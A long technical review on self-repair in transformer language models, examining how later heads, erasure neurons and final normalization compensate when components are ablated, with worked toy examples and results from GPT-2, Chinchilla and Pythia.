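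The self-repair rule works only for a complete removal. If someone sets $x$ to 5 instead of 0, the rule still adds 3, so the output becomes 8 and the error grows from 2 to 5. The rule $f(x,u)=u-x$, which McGrath and colleagues don't include, would correct errors in general. It adds 3 when $x$ is 0 and subtracts 2 when $x$ is 5, so the output is 3 in both cases. This requires access to $u$ by a route that the disturbance doesn't affect. In a transformer, the context could still reach a later head from other token positions or from parts of the stream that the ablation didn't change.

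### Four systems that survive damage differently

The toy model's responses are all or nothing, but real components usually respond only partially. Four invented systems illustrate how different kinds of partial recovery affect the measurements.

Two copies of a signal, each with the value 1, feed into a component that caps their sum at 1, so that $y=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$. The output is 1 with both copies or with either one alone. Self-repair is zero because removing one copy doesn't change the output, even when the other is held fixed. No part responds to the removal, and the output can't return to its target because it never leaves it. The softmax at the end of a language model acts as a similar cap. A token that leads its only rival by 10 logits has a probability of 99.995%, and a lead of 9 still gives 99.988%, so a large drop in logits may barely change the probabilities.

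Suppose a main component adds 1 to the output, and a backup adds 0.7 only if the main component is missing. Removing the main component lowers the output from 1 to 0.7. Self-repair is the direct loss of 1 minus the actual loss of 0.3, which is 0.7.

In an example adapted from Rushing and Nanda, an early component writes $x = 1$ and a later one erases 70% of it by writing $-0.7x$, so the intact output is 0.3. When the early component is removed, the later one has nothing to erase, and the output is 0. The direct loss is again 1 and the actual loss is 0.3, so self-repair is again 0.7.

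Four layers each halve the distance between the state and 1. Starting from 0, the state goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. If someone resets it to 0 after the first layer, the other three bring it to 0.875. If the reset comes after the third layer instead, only one layer is left and the output is 0.5.

Self-repair gives the backup and the eraser the same score, although one system keeps most of its answer and the other loses all of it. The surviving share tells them apart:

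$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{y_{\text{ablated}} - y_{\text{baseline}}}{y_{\text{intact}} - y_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The baseline is the output when no signal is present, and it is zero in all four systems. In a real model, the baseline might be the logit difference between two names when the prompt gives no reason to prefer either.

| System | Intact output | Output after damage | Self-repair | Surviving share |
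|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies with a cap, one removed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Main component removed, backup responds | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% |
| Early component removed, eraser responds | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Halving layers, reset after layer 1 | 0.9375 | 0.875 | 0.4375 | 93% |
| Halving layers, reset after layer 3 | 0.9375 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 53% |

For the halving layers, self-repair is the amount the reset removed from the running sum, minus the final loss. The score is 0.4375 for both resets, but the remaining layers undo seven eighths of the damage after the early reset and only half after the late one. The surviving share can also be misleading, because it is highest for the two copies, where nothing was repaired. We therefore need to know both measures and which components changed.

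### Why shrinking a disturbance is not enough

Erasure can look like the approach to a target because it makes disturbances smaller. Adding 1 to the early component's output raises the final output by only 0.3. A stack of erasers that each remove half of the state follows the first rule below, and a stack of layers that each halve the distance to a target $u$ follows the second:

$$s \leftarrow s - \tfrac{1}{2}s = \tfrac{1}{2}s, \qquad\qquad s \leftarrow s + \tfrac{1}{2}(u-s) = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}u.$$

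If two runs with the same context start a distance of 1 apart, four layers of either kind bring them to within 0.0625 of each other. The erasers move both runs towards zero whatever the context is, like the program that sets a variable to zero, only more slowly, while the other layers move them towards $u$. The two kinds of layer differ only in the term $\tfrac{1}{2}u$, which cancels when we subtract one run from the other, so measurements of how fast disturbances shrink can't detect it.

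This limits what we can conclude from another finding in the 2026 paper by Fernando and Guitchounts. They combined the responses of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to a small disturbance and found that effectively only about seven of 4,096 input directions remain at the end, meaning that disturbances in a few directions outweigh those in all the others. Training seems to produce this bottleneck, since the figure for OLMo 3 7B, another open model, fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it. Most small disturbances therefore have comparatively little effect on the final state, but this would be true whether the network erased them or steered towards an answer.

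### Tests for a return to a target

If a forward pass returns to a target, it should recover from additions as well as removals. The backup fails this test because it stays inactive when someone doubles the main component's output, leaving a final output of 2. The halving layers pass because an extra 1 after the first layer shrinks to 0.125 by the end. The two copies also appear to pass, because the cap absorbs a third copy. It is therefore also necessary to check that later components respond to the error.

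Recovery should also extend to disturbances of several sizes and kinds. Ahmad and colleagues note that complete deletion tests only one size of disturbance, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. Testing only complete deletion would be misleading for the backup, where removing half of the main component's output leaves 0.5, less than the 0.7 that remains after removing all of it. A proportional response doesn't settle whether a system is optimizing, because both the eraser and the halving layers have one. It also helps to vary the kind of damage, for example by removing several components, adding noise, skipping a layer or corrupting the prompt. A backup for one head may not compensate for most of these.

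Recovery should be better when more layers remain after a disturbance. In the halving system, a disturbance with $k$ layers still to come shrinks to $(1/2)^k$ of its size. Real layers differ in function, so we can expect only a rough trend. In the 2025 experiment by Fernando and Guitchounts, however, the stream recovered poorly from a move at layer 0, when it had the most layers left. A disturbance that early may destroy information that all the later layers depend on. A fair comparison would use disturbances of similar size at many depths. Even a clear trend wouldn't rule out erasure, because a longer stack of erasers also shrinks a disturbance more.

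The target has to depend on the context. After the same disturbance, "The Colosseum is in" should still lead to "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" to "Paris". If both runs drifted towards the same frequent word instead, the differences between them would shrink without either run recovering its answer. This is a realistic possibility, because *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers favour frequent tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. A damaged model might be left with the early guess. However, the model can't be expected to recover from a disturbance that puts it outside the basin. For example, if researchers replace the Colosseum prompt's whole stream at every position with the one from the Louvre prompt, no trace of the Colosseum remains, and the model can only answer "Paris".

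Finally, recovery should restore correct answers, not just the intact model's answers. Suppose a head favours a wrong token and researchers ablate it. A network that works to reduce prediction error should let that token's logit fall, while one that only preserves its output would push it back up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), which studies prompts with missing, replaced or misspelled words, uses some scores that compare the model's answer with the correct one and another that checks whether the model produces the same tokens as it did for the clean prompt. A full recovery satisfies both kinds of score when the model answers the clean prompt correctly, so researchers need prompts that the intact model gets wrong to tell the two kinds of recovery apart.

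## Removing layers and heads on single tasks

Researchers discovered self-repair while trying to find which parts of a model perform a given task, and compensation made this harder. They weren't testing whether a forward pass returns to a target, but their experiments still bear on that question because each one uses a narrow task with a known right answer. That made it possible to trace which components wrote the answer and which ones changed when those components were removed.

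### How GPT-2 Small chooses a name

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes one kind of sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification. They built the sentences from 15 templates and filled in names, places and objects at random. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the gap averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

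One can solve the task by listing the names so far, dropping any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that do roughly this. Some of them detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the last token, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John". These later heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The first number is the layer, from 0 to 11 in this 12-layer model, and the second is the head's position in that layer, also counted from zero.

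Wang and colleagues used a method they called path patching to find the heads that write the answer. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, then recomputed the logits while holding the other attention heads at their intact values. This measures the head's direct effect only approximately, because the MLP layers can still respond. On average, the three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

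The same search found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that also attend to the right name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, since a confident mistake incurs a high loss in training.

### Knocking out the name movers

Most kinds of head in this circuit come in several copies. To see whether they had missed any, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These heads write the answer, so the model should have done much worse, but the gap fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. Without the relevant information, the model should favor neither name, so if we take zero as the baseline, the surviving share is 95%. Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero ablation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), and the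 gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a surviving share of 89%.

Wang and colleagues then ran path patching again on the damaged model. Heads that had pushed the output only slightly toward the right name were now the main contributors. They set aside the heads whose role they already knew and called the eight others with the largest effects "backup name movers". They admit that the cutoff was arbitrary.

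The eight backup name movers differ from one another, and at least some were doing something else before the ablation. In the intact model, only four resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, which doesn't change the difference between the two names' logits. One prefers the first "John" and copies it, and one attends to the second "John".

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have responded to the removal of the name movers. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, and heads in one layer run in parallel, so removing the name movers doesn't change these two heads' inputs. Their measured effect could change only because later MLP layers or the final normalization processed the same output differently. Ahmad and colleagues therefore excluded both heads from their 2026 reanalysis. They found that seven of the ten heads they could test respond in the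 opposite direction to the name movers' signal and in proportion to it.

Components outside the 26 heads also contribute to this task. Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the full model and from the circuit alone, to see whether the two would still behave alike. When they searched for the sets that caused the most disagreement, the gaps differed by as much as 3.09 logits, which is 87% of the intact gap. The MLP layers are also redundant. The model still did the task well after the removal of any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when all the MLP layers after the first were removed together.

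One condition for a return to a target is that the recovered answer depends on the context, and the knockout result meets it. The names change from sentence to sentence, and the damaged model still gives the right one a higher probability. The knockout doesn't touch the earlier heads that detect the repeated name and pass this on, so the backup heads have their own access to the information they need. Spare circuitry could produce this result without correcting any error, but erasure alone could not, since it would leave the names about equally likely once the name movers were gone.

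### How a head suppresses a copy

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the negative name movers do, concentrating on head 10.7. It opens with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers tend to predict words that have already occurred, so they raise the logit of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

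The detection step relies on attention. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from each position up to that point. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. In head 10.7, the query for a stream that currently predicts "love" matches the key for a position that contains "love". McDougall and colleagues tested this over the whole vocabulary, using the direction that raises each token's logit as the input for the query. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the same token. They also calculated how the head's output changes the logits when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

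They then ablated everything in the head except these two operations. On ordinary web text, the remaining operations preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for instance, the head lowers the logit of a second "Adobe", which makes the right word, "passwords", more probable. The head thus does this regularly, whether or not anyone has damaged the model.

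The head lowers the model's average loss, but McDougall and colleagues found almost as many cases where it made the prediction worse as cases where it made it better. This fits a rule of thumb better than it fits the correction of individual errors. The rule would be to lower the probability of words that have just occurred, since the model tends to predict them too strongly.

The rule explains what happens in the name task. The name movers raise the logit for "Mary", and head 10.7 responds to this prediction by pushing the logit back down. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction, so the head subtracts less from "Mary", which offsets part of the loss. This corresponds to erasure in the toy model by McGrath and colleagues. To confirm the connection, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers with one from a sentence with unrelated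 names. Both heads normally attend more to the right name than to the wrong one, but after the replacement the difference in attention was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

Wang and colleagues had noticed that head 10.7 slightly favored the right name over the wrong one after the knockout. Weaker opposition to the right name can't explain this by itself, because that could at most reduce the head's effect to zero. The likely explanation is that the head lowers the scores of whichever names it attends to, and that it now lowered the wrong name's score slightly more than the right one's.

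The negative heads also respond to a surplus. McDougall and colleagues added varying amounts of name mover 9.9's output to the stream from which the negative heads compute their queries. The more they added, the more the negative heads attended to the correct name. This resembles correction in both directions, which is one sign of a return to a target, but an eraser also responds to both more and less input.

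Head 11.10 often backs up head 10.7. If researchers ablate 10.7, the copied word keeps a higher logit, so 11.10 suppresses it more. If the two heads together hold the model's confidence at some level, they would be a feedback mechanism of the kind Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described. One reason to think they do is that 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, while most heads increase it. But McDougall and colleagues list reducing overconfidence as only one of three theories about why such heads form, and they say the effect on confidence may be incidental. None of the researchers identified a level of confidence that the heads restore.

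### Relaxed opposition and backup heads

To find out how much of the repair comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and looked at every attention head downstream of them. For each head $c$, they measured its contribution to the gap between the two names before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. The head's share of the self-repair is then

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

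where the sum runs over all the later heads. If a head went from −1.0 to −0.4 while the later heads together gained 2.0, its share would be 0.6 out of 2.0, or 30%. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. The sum covers only attention heads, so the figure doesn't include repair by MLP layers or by the final normalization.

The other 61% came from heads that do something different, including the backups. McDougall and colleagues compared the two groups by combining the name movers' weights with those of later heads, for 141 names, which shows how a name copied by a name mover affects where the later heads attend.

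| Type of head | When the name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to "Mary" more | lowers its logit | attends less, so lowers it less |
| Backup | attends to "Mary" less | raises its logit | attends more, so raises it more |

Both kinds of head respond to the name movers' output, and neither needs to detect damage. For the backup heads, that output acts much like the "done" signal in the iterative inference hypothesis.

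If backup heads were returning the prediction to a target, they would have to respond to how strongly the model already predicts "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested this by splitting the name movers' output into the part that directly raises the logit of the right name and everything else. They removed the first part from what later heads use to compute their queries. This made little difference to most backup heads, so the signal that holds them back must lie mainly in the rest of the output.

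This is evidence against the idea that backup heads measure the remaining error and correct it. They seem to react to some other trace of the name movers' activity, which could in principle hold them back even if the name movers had copied the name too weakly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the trace might itself reflect how much the name movers have written. McDougall and colleagues couldn't determine what the trace represents, and they also found that the simple account of copy suppression is incomplete for the negative heads, whose attention depends partly on the same unexplained directions.

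It is unclear how far these details carry over to other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two clearest copy suppressors are among the three heads that most oppose the right name. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, but they had no comparable account of the mechanism in larger models.

### Removing whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while planning to automate ablation studies. They tested Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts. Each prompt combines a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They call the prompts the Counterfact dataset, which comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). However, Ahmad and colleagues used a smaller dataset from the same project,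 Known-Facts, which has the same number of prompts, so the prompts may come from there instead.

For every prompt, they resample-ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn at the last token. Averaged over the 15 replacements, the direct effect of the ablated layer was close to zero. The ablation changed only the last position, so later attention layers could still read information about Honus Wagner from earlier positions.

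*The Hydra Effect* compared each layer's direct effect on the top token with the total effect of ablating it. In most of the network, the two were largely unrelated. Early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, since later layers depend on what they compute. In the last layers the two measures agreed much better, because few layers are left to respond. In the layers between, ablating a layer with a large direct effect often had a surprisingly small total effect.

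In two illustrated cases, McGrath and colleagues ablated an earlier attention layer (layer 18 in one of them), and attention layer 20 then raised the logit of the answer much more than it had in the intact model. The other attention layers hardly changed. This is the clearest form of the hydra effect. It occurred even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause. McGrath and colleagues concede that the name doesn't quite fit, because sometimes only one head grows in importance, and on average the model still ends up worse off than before the ablation.

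Many late MLP layers, by contrast, lower the logit of the token that the model is about to predict. After the ablation, their effects followed the same pattern from layer to layer, but they lowered the logit by less. So the answer's logit lost the ablated layer's contribution, but layer 20 made up some of the loss and the late MLP layers subtracted less.

### How much later layers make up for

McGrath and colleagues described these first results as largely anecdotal and went on to measure compensation across all prompts and layers. They added up the changes in direct effect after the ablation:

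$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later attention}} \Delta\text{DE} + \sum_{\text{later MLP}} \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the divisor in the final normalization stays fixed, this sum equals self-repair, because the change in the logit is the change in the ablated layer's direct effect plus the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. For each layer, they then fitted a line predicting the compensation on each prompt from the layer's direct effect on that prompt. A slope of one would mean that the later layers make up for the whole loss on average.

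The slope was below one at every layer after layer 13. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that contributed 1.0 to the logit on one prompt and 2.0 on another would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3 on the first and 0.6 on the second.

The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. This percentage measures how predictable the compensation is, not how much of the loss it restores. A network that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would score 100%.

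The source of the compensation changes with depth. After ablations in early layers, later attention layers account for more of the change. By layer 22, the MLP layers' response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all the compensation comes from MLP layers that lower the answer's logit less than they did before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues credit the 92% to the hydra effect, but the strongest relationship in their data has little to do with one attention layer compensating for another.

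A recovery of 70% can therefore mean either that later MLP layers stop subtracting from the logit or that a later attention layer starts adding to it. The formula gives the same figure in both cases, as it did for the invented eraser and backup, but the answer has a new source only in the second. The breakdown by layer type suggests that both happen in Chinchilla 7B, with the first more common near layer 23.

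The results by depth offer little support for the idea that the model returns to a target. If it did, recovery should generally be better when more layers remain. Ablating early layers caused large losses, but the method can't measure how well the model recovered, because it compares compensation with a layer's direct effect, and these layers have almost no direct effect. The measurements also don't show whether layer 20 replaces the information that the missing layer would have passed on or only its direct effect on the logit. McGrath and colleagues note that they would need to ablate several layers together to find out.

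### What complete removal leaves open

Knockouts on these tasks show that later components make up for much, but not all, of a loss. They show much less about why. In each of the main ablations, the researchers removed everything a component contributes to the task, so they couldn't tell a head that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the loss. The straight line that McGrath and colleagues found doesn't settle this, because it comes from comparing different prompts. They didn't remove a quarter, a half and then all of a layer's output on the same prompt.

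Because the intact models get almost all of the prompts right, it is also hard to tell whether self-repair restores the correct answer or whatever the model would have said. Wang and colleagues found that the intact model makes more mistakes when a sentence about Mary having a good day comes between the two halves of the store example. "Mary" then occurs twice as well, and the model prefers the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time. Ablating the name movers on such sentences would be a better test. If the backup heads then wrote "John" too, they would be reproducing the model's mistake instead of correcting it.

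Rushing and Nanda objected that these studies were narrow in two further ways. The work on names used one type of sentence, and the work on Chinchilla 7B used one set of facts. The Chinchilla work also removed whole layers, so it couldn't show which heads within layer 20 had responded. McGrath and colleagues had asked whether the same heads compensate on different prompts and how often the effect occurs across a model's training text. A network that generally moves back towards good predictions should compensate on most kinds of text, whereas one that merely has a few spare heads for copying names or recalling facts might compensate only on prompts like these.

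## Removing heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. They ran models on text from The Pile, the large, varied dataset used to train the Pythia models, and ablated one attention head at a time by replacing its output with one from an unrelated passage. They tested seven models: Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, GPT-2 small, medium and large, and Llama-7B. They used 1 million tokens for most models, including Pythia-1B.

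A given head has almost no direct effect on most tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly reflect cases with nothing to repair. For their main comparison, Rushing and Nanda therefore selected, for each head separately, the 2% of tokens on which it had its highest direct effect (about 20,000 out of a million). On these tokens the head strongly favours the right answer. The filter makes it easier to see whether later components replace what the head normally does, but it leaves out tokens on which the head makes the prediction worse.

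### Common, incomplete and irregular

In all the model families, when a head in the later layers was removed, later components often made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda mark a region of breakage in the early layers, where removing a head made later components work worse. McGrath and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they removed whole layers from Chinchilla 7B. In both cases, the breakage is evidence against the idea that the model returns to a target, although early heads also supply information that many later components need.

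The repair was usually incomplete. Even for the heads with clear self-repair, the correct token's logit fell slightly but noticeably on average. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. For head 20.14, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the head's direct effect, even though that effect was often large. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may make up for nearly everything this head contributes, in which case the logit would hardly depend on the size of that contribution.

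They had suspected that the results in Chinchilla 7B were irregular because removing a whole layer is so drastic, but self-repair was just as hard to predict when they removed single heads. They reject any simple rule, such as that the model recovers 70% of the direct effect of every late head.

On some tokens, self-repair was far larger than the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it causes later changes that add 0.8, the logit ends up 0.3 higher than in the intact run, so the model predicts the token better without a head that was helping. Overshoot alone doesn't rule out a return to a target, because feedback systems can overshoot too. They normally have time to correct the excess, whereas a forward pass may end first. The weak relation between the size of the loss and the size of the repair is harder to reconcile with a return to a target,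 because a system that corrects errors has to respond to their size.

### Repair with nothing left to respond

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating heads in the last layer of the Pythia models, which contradicted their expectation that nearly all of it would come from later attention heads and MLP layers. In these models, the attention heads and the MLP layer at the same depth read the same input and run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer. When Rushing and Nanda ablated such a head, the logit still often fell by less than the head's direct effect.

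The cause is the divisor $\sigma$, which changes with the size of the final residual stream. Let $\sigma$ be its value in the intact run and $\sigma'$ its value after the ablation. For a head with nothing downstream except normalization, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where "logit" is the correct token's logit in the intact run, measured from the average over all tokens. Subtracting the change in the direct effect gives the self-repair:

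$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right).$$

The second bracket is the logit that remains without the head. If the stream shrinks, the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is above one, so normalization enlarges this remainder. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. The self-repair is then 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

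Removing a head usually shrinks the stream for a geometric reason. Write $h$ for the head's output and $r$ for the rest of the stream. The squared length of the whole is

$$\|r+h\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + 2\,r\cdot h + \|h\|^2.$$

Zero ablation removes the last two terms, so the stream gets shorter unless the head's output strongly opposed the rest of the stream. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output from an unrelated text. This output may have a similar length, which would roughly restore the last term, but it is unlikely to align with the present stream, so the middle term is not restored. The stream then shrinks mainly when the head's original output aligned with those of the other components. Rushing and Nanda think such alignment is common, especially on tokens the head strongly predicts, since other components are probably predicting them too.

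They checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect, they compared the divisor before and after each kind of ablation.

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the divisor shrank |
|---|---|
| Output from another text (resample) | 90.66% |
| Average output (mean) | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

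The divisor changed by only a few percent, but the change applies to the whole logit. When two tokens are 10 logits apart, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda often regard a head's direct effect as significant once it exceeds 1. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head had been increasing it. Zero ablation can therefore exaggerate self-repair, so Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid it or hold the divisor fixed.

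### Why normalization doesn't correct errors

This mechanism has little in common with error correction. The second formula shows this if we vary the head's contribution while keeping the logit at 10 and the ratio at 1.02.

| Head's direct effect | Self-repair from normalization | Share of the direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 198% |
| 0.5 | 0.190 | 38% |
| 2.0 | 0.160 | 8% |

The repair gets slightly smaller as the loss grows. In a real model, removing a head that writes more may also shrink the stream more, so the ratio wouldn't stay fixed. But the repair still depends largely on how much the rest of the network contributes to the token's logit, which can differ greatly between two tokens to which the head contributes equally. This accounts for some of the irregularity and some of the overshoot when a head contributes little to a token with a high logit.

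Normalization also can't restore the right answer once removing a head has put a wrong token ahead of it. Normalization multiplies every gap between two logits by the same factor, so their order stays the same, apart from the small influence of the constant that LayerNorm adds at the end. A smaller divisor therefore widens the wrong token's lead. The correct token's logit may still rise, and the formula for self-repair counts that rise as repair.

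It is hard to say how much of the repair on ordinary text comes from normalization. Rushing and Nanda divided normalization's contribution by the head's direct effect on each token. Some of the fractions were so extreme that their average was meaningless, so they clipped each one to between 0% and 100%. The average was then around 30% in many layers of most models. They warn that this figure is only a rough guide, and that it could partly reflect normalization outweighing the head's direct effect on about 30% of tokens. The figure is also a share of the direct effect, although the paper elsewhere presents it as a share of self-repair. If all later changes together restored 60% of a direct effect, and normalization restored 30%, normalization would account for half of the repair.

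Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, provide independent evidence that the divisor matters. They calculated the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages from a filtered version of The Pile, once with the divisor held fixed and once with it recalculated after subtracting the head's output from the final stream. No other component could respond, so only normalization could cause a difference. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the recalculated effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). This measure ignores the direction of the difference, so it doesn't measure how often normalization offsets a loss. Subtracting the whole output also resembles zero ablation, which changes the divisor most.

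Baroni and colleagues then made versions of GPT-2 without this source of repair by replacing the divisor with a fixed number in one place after another, retraining the model briefly after each change. On the filtered text, these versions' prediction error was at most 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's. The two ways of calculating direct effects now agreed exactly. Ablating heads in these models would show how much self-repair remains when normalization can't contribute, but Baroni and colleagues used them to test other methods.

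Their results suggest that the divisor helps regulate confidence in an undamaged model, and its contribution to self-repair looks like a by-product. GPT-2 Medium became overconfident when its divisor was fixed. A few neurons in its last MLP layer, known as confidence neurons, write large outputs that shift all logits about equally, leaving the order of the tokens unchanged. Ablating these neurons increased the original model's prediction error but had no effect on the version with a fixed divisor. The neurons evidently work by increasing the norm of the residual stream, which makes the divisor larger and the predictions less certain.

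### Erasure neurons

Normalization leaves much of the repair unexplained. McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLP layers often subtract less from a token's logit after an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda traced this to individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron with the largest compensating change.

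In most cases this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call such neurons erasure neurons. Although these neurons lowered the correct token's logit, the MLP layer as a whole usually raised it. A neuron counts as an erasure neuron only if how much it lowers the logit depends on the head's output. If an earlier component causes both the head to raise a token's logit and the neuron to lower it, removing the head leaves the neuron unchanged and repairs nothing.

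A few neurons can account for a large part of the compensation. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. The top few neurons together often accounted for most of the layer's repair.

This result is hard to judge, because anyone who ranks thousands of changes will find some large ones at the top of the list. The top neurons can even add up to more than the total repair, since other neurons change in the opposite direction. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this and estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel but whose absolute values add up to a substantial total. Erasure neurons also don't dominate the top of the list in every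 model. In Llama-7B, only the highest-ranked neuron typically lowered the correct logit in the intact run.

The neurons that compensate change from one text to another. For head 10.11, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each of the selected tokens. No neuron appeared in the top ten on more than 16% of them, although the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt. This pattern fits better with a large population of neurons that each suppress certain groups of tokens than with a dedicated backup, which would presumably compensate whenever the head was missing. Which neurons suppress their tokens less after an ablation would then depend on the token that the head had been promoting.

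Such opposition is a normal part of a forward pass. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of individual neurons and of the separate channels in each head's output, in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. At that ratio, a net total of 10 logits is the result of components adding about 80 and subtracting about 70. Because the opposition is so large, even a slight change in it could offset the loss of a head. However, Oskin measured undisturbed runs, so we can't tell from these totals which of the opposing components depend on a particular head.

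### When the head was doing harm

Some heads lower the logit of the correct token, and ablating them can show whether self-repair restores the correct answer or the model's original output. If a head has a direct effect of −0.5, removing it should by itself raise the correct logit by 0.5. The rest of the network should push the logit back down only if self-repair restores the original output.

Rushing and Nanda expect self-repair to be negative in such cases, meaning that the compensation would lower the correct logit again. If they are right, self-repair on ordinary text restores the intact model's output, including its mistakes. Their plots of individual heads and tokens extend to negative direct effects, but they give no separate figure for these. Their averages cover the tokens on which a head helps most, where preserving the output and favouring the right answer usually require the same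 change.

The mechanisms they found don't settle the question either. A neuron that writes −0.7 times whatever a head writes would behave as they expect. If the head lowers a token by 0.5, the neuron adds 0.35 in the intact run, and removing the head also removes that 0.35. Real neurons are less symmetrical. Their nonlinear functions typically output little or nothing for negative inputs, so a neuron that opposes a head when the head raises a token may not do so when the head lowers it.

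Normalization can increase or reduce the effect of removing a head. If the correct logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is −0.5, a ratio of 1.02 gives a self-repair of +0.21. The logit then rises by 0.71 instead of 0.5, which takes it further from its intact value. But if the head was writing against the rest of the stream, removing it can make the stream longer. A ratio of 0.98 gives a self-repair of −0.21, and the logit rises by only 0.29.

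The clearest example of self-repair restoring a harmful contribution comes from two copy suppression heads in GPT-2 Small, 10.7 and 11.10. Both lower the logit of the right name in the name task, and when 10.7 is removed, the later head 11.10 often suppresses copied words more. But this is only one pair of heads, and lowering overconfident predictions may be useful on average even when it hurts on a particular sentence. The idea that self-repair restores mistakes is therefore plausible but poorly tested. Repeating the main measurement on the 2% of tokens where each head has its lowest direct effect would test it much better.

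### Newer and larger models

Studies of newer models have gone back to single tasks, so they only partially replicate the earlier work. Gupta and colleagues studied the name task in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and two families of models at several sizes. In six Pythia models, they zeroed or weakened the heads that retrieve the right name until the heads' direct contribution to the logit gap between the two names fell by roughly 0.8 logits. They then tested the models on 2,000 new prompts.

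| Pythia model | Direct loss | Actual change in the gap | Self-repair as a share of the direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

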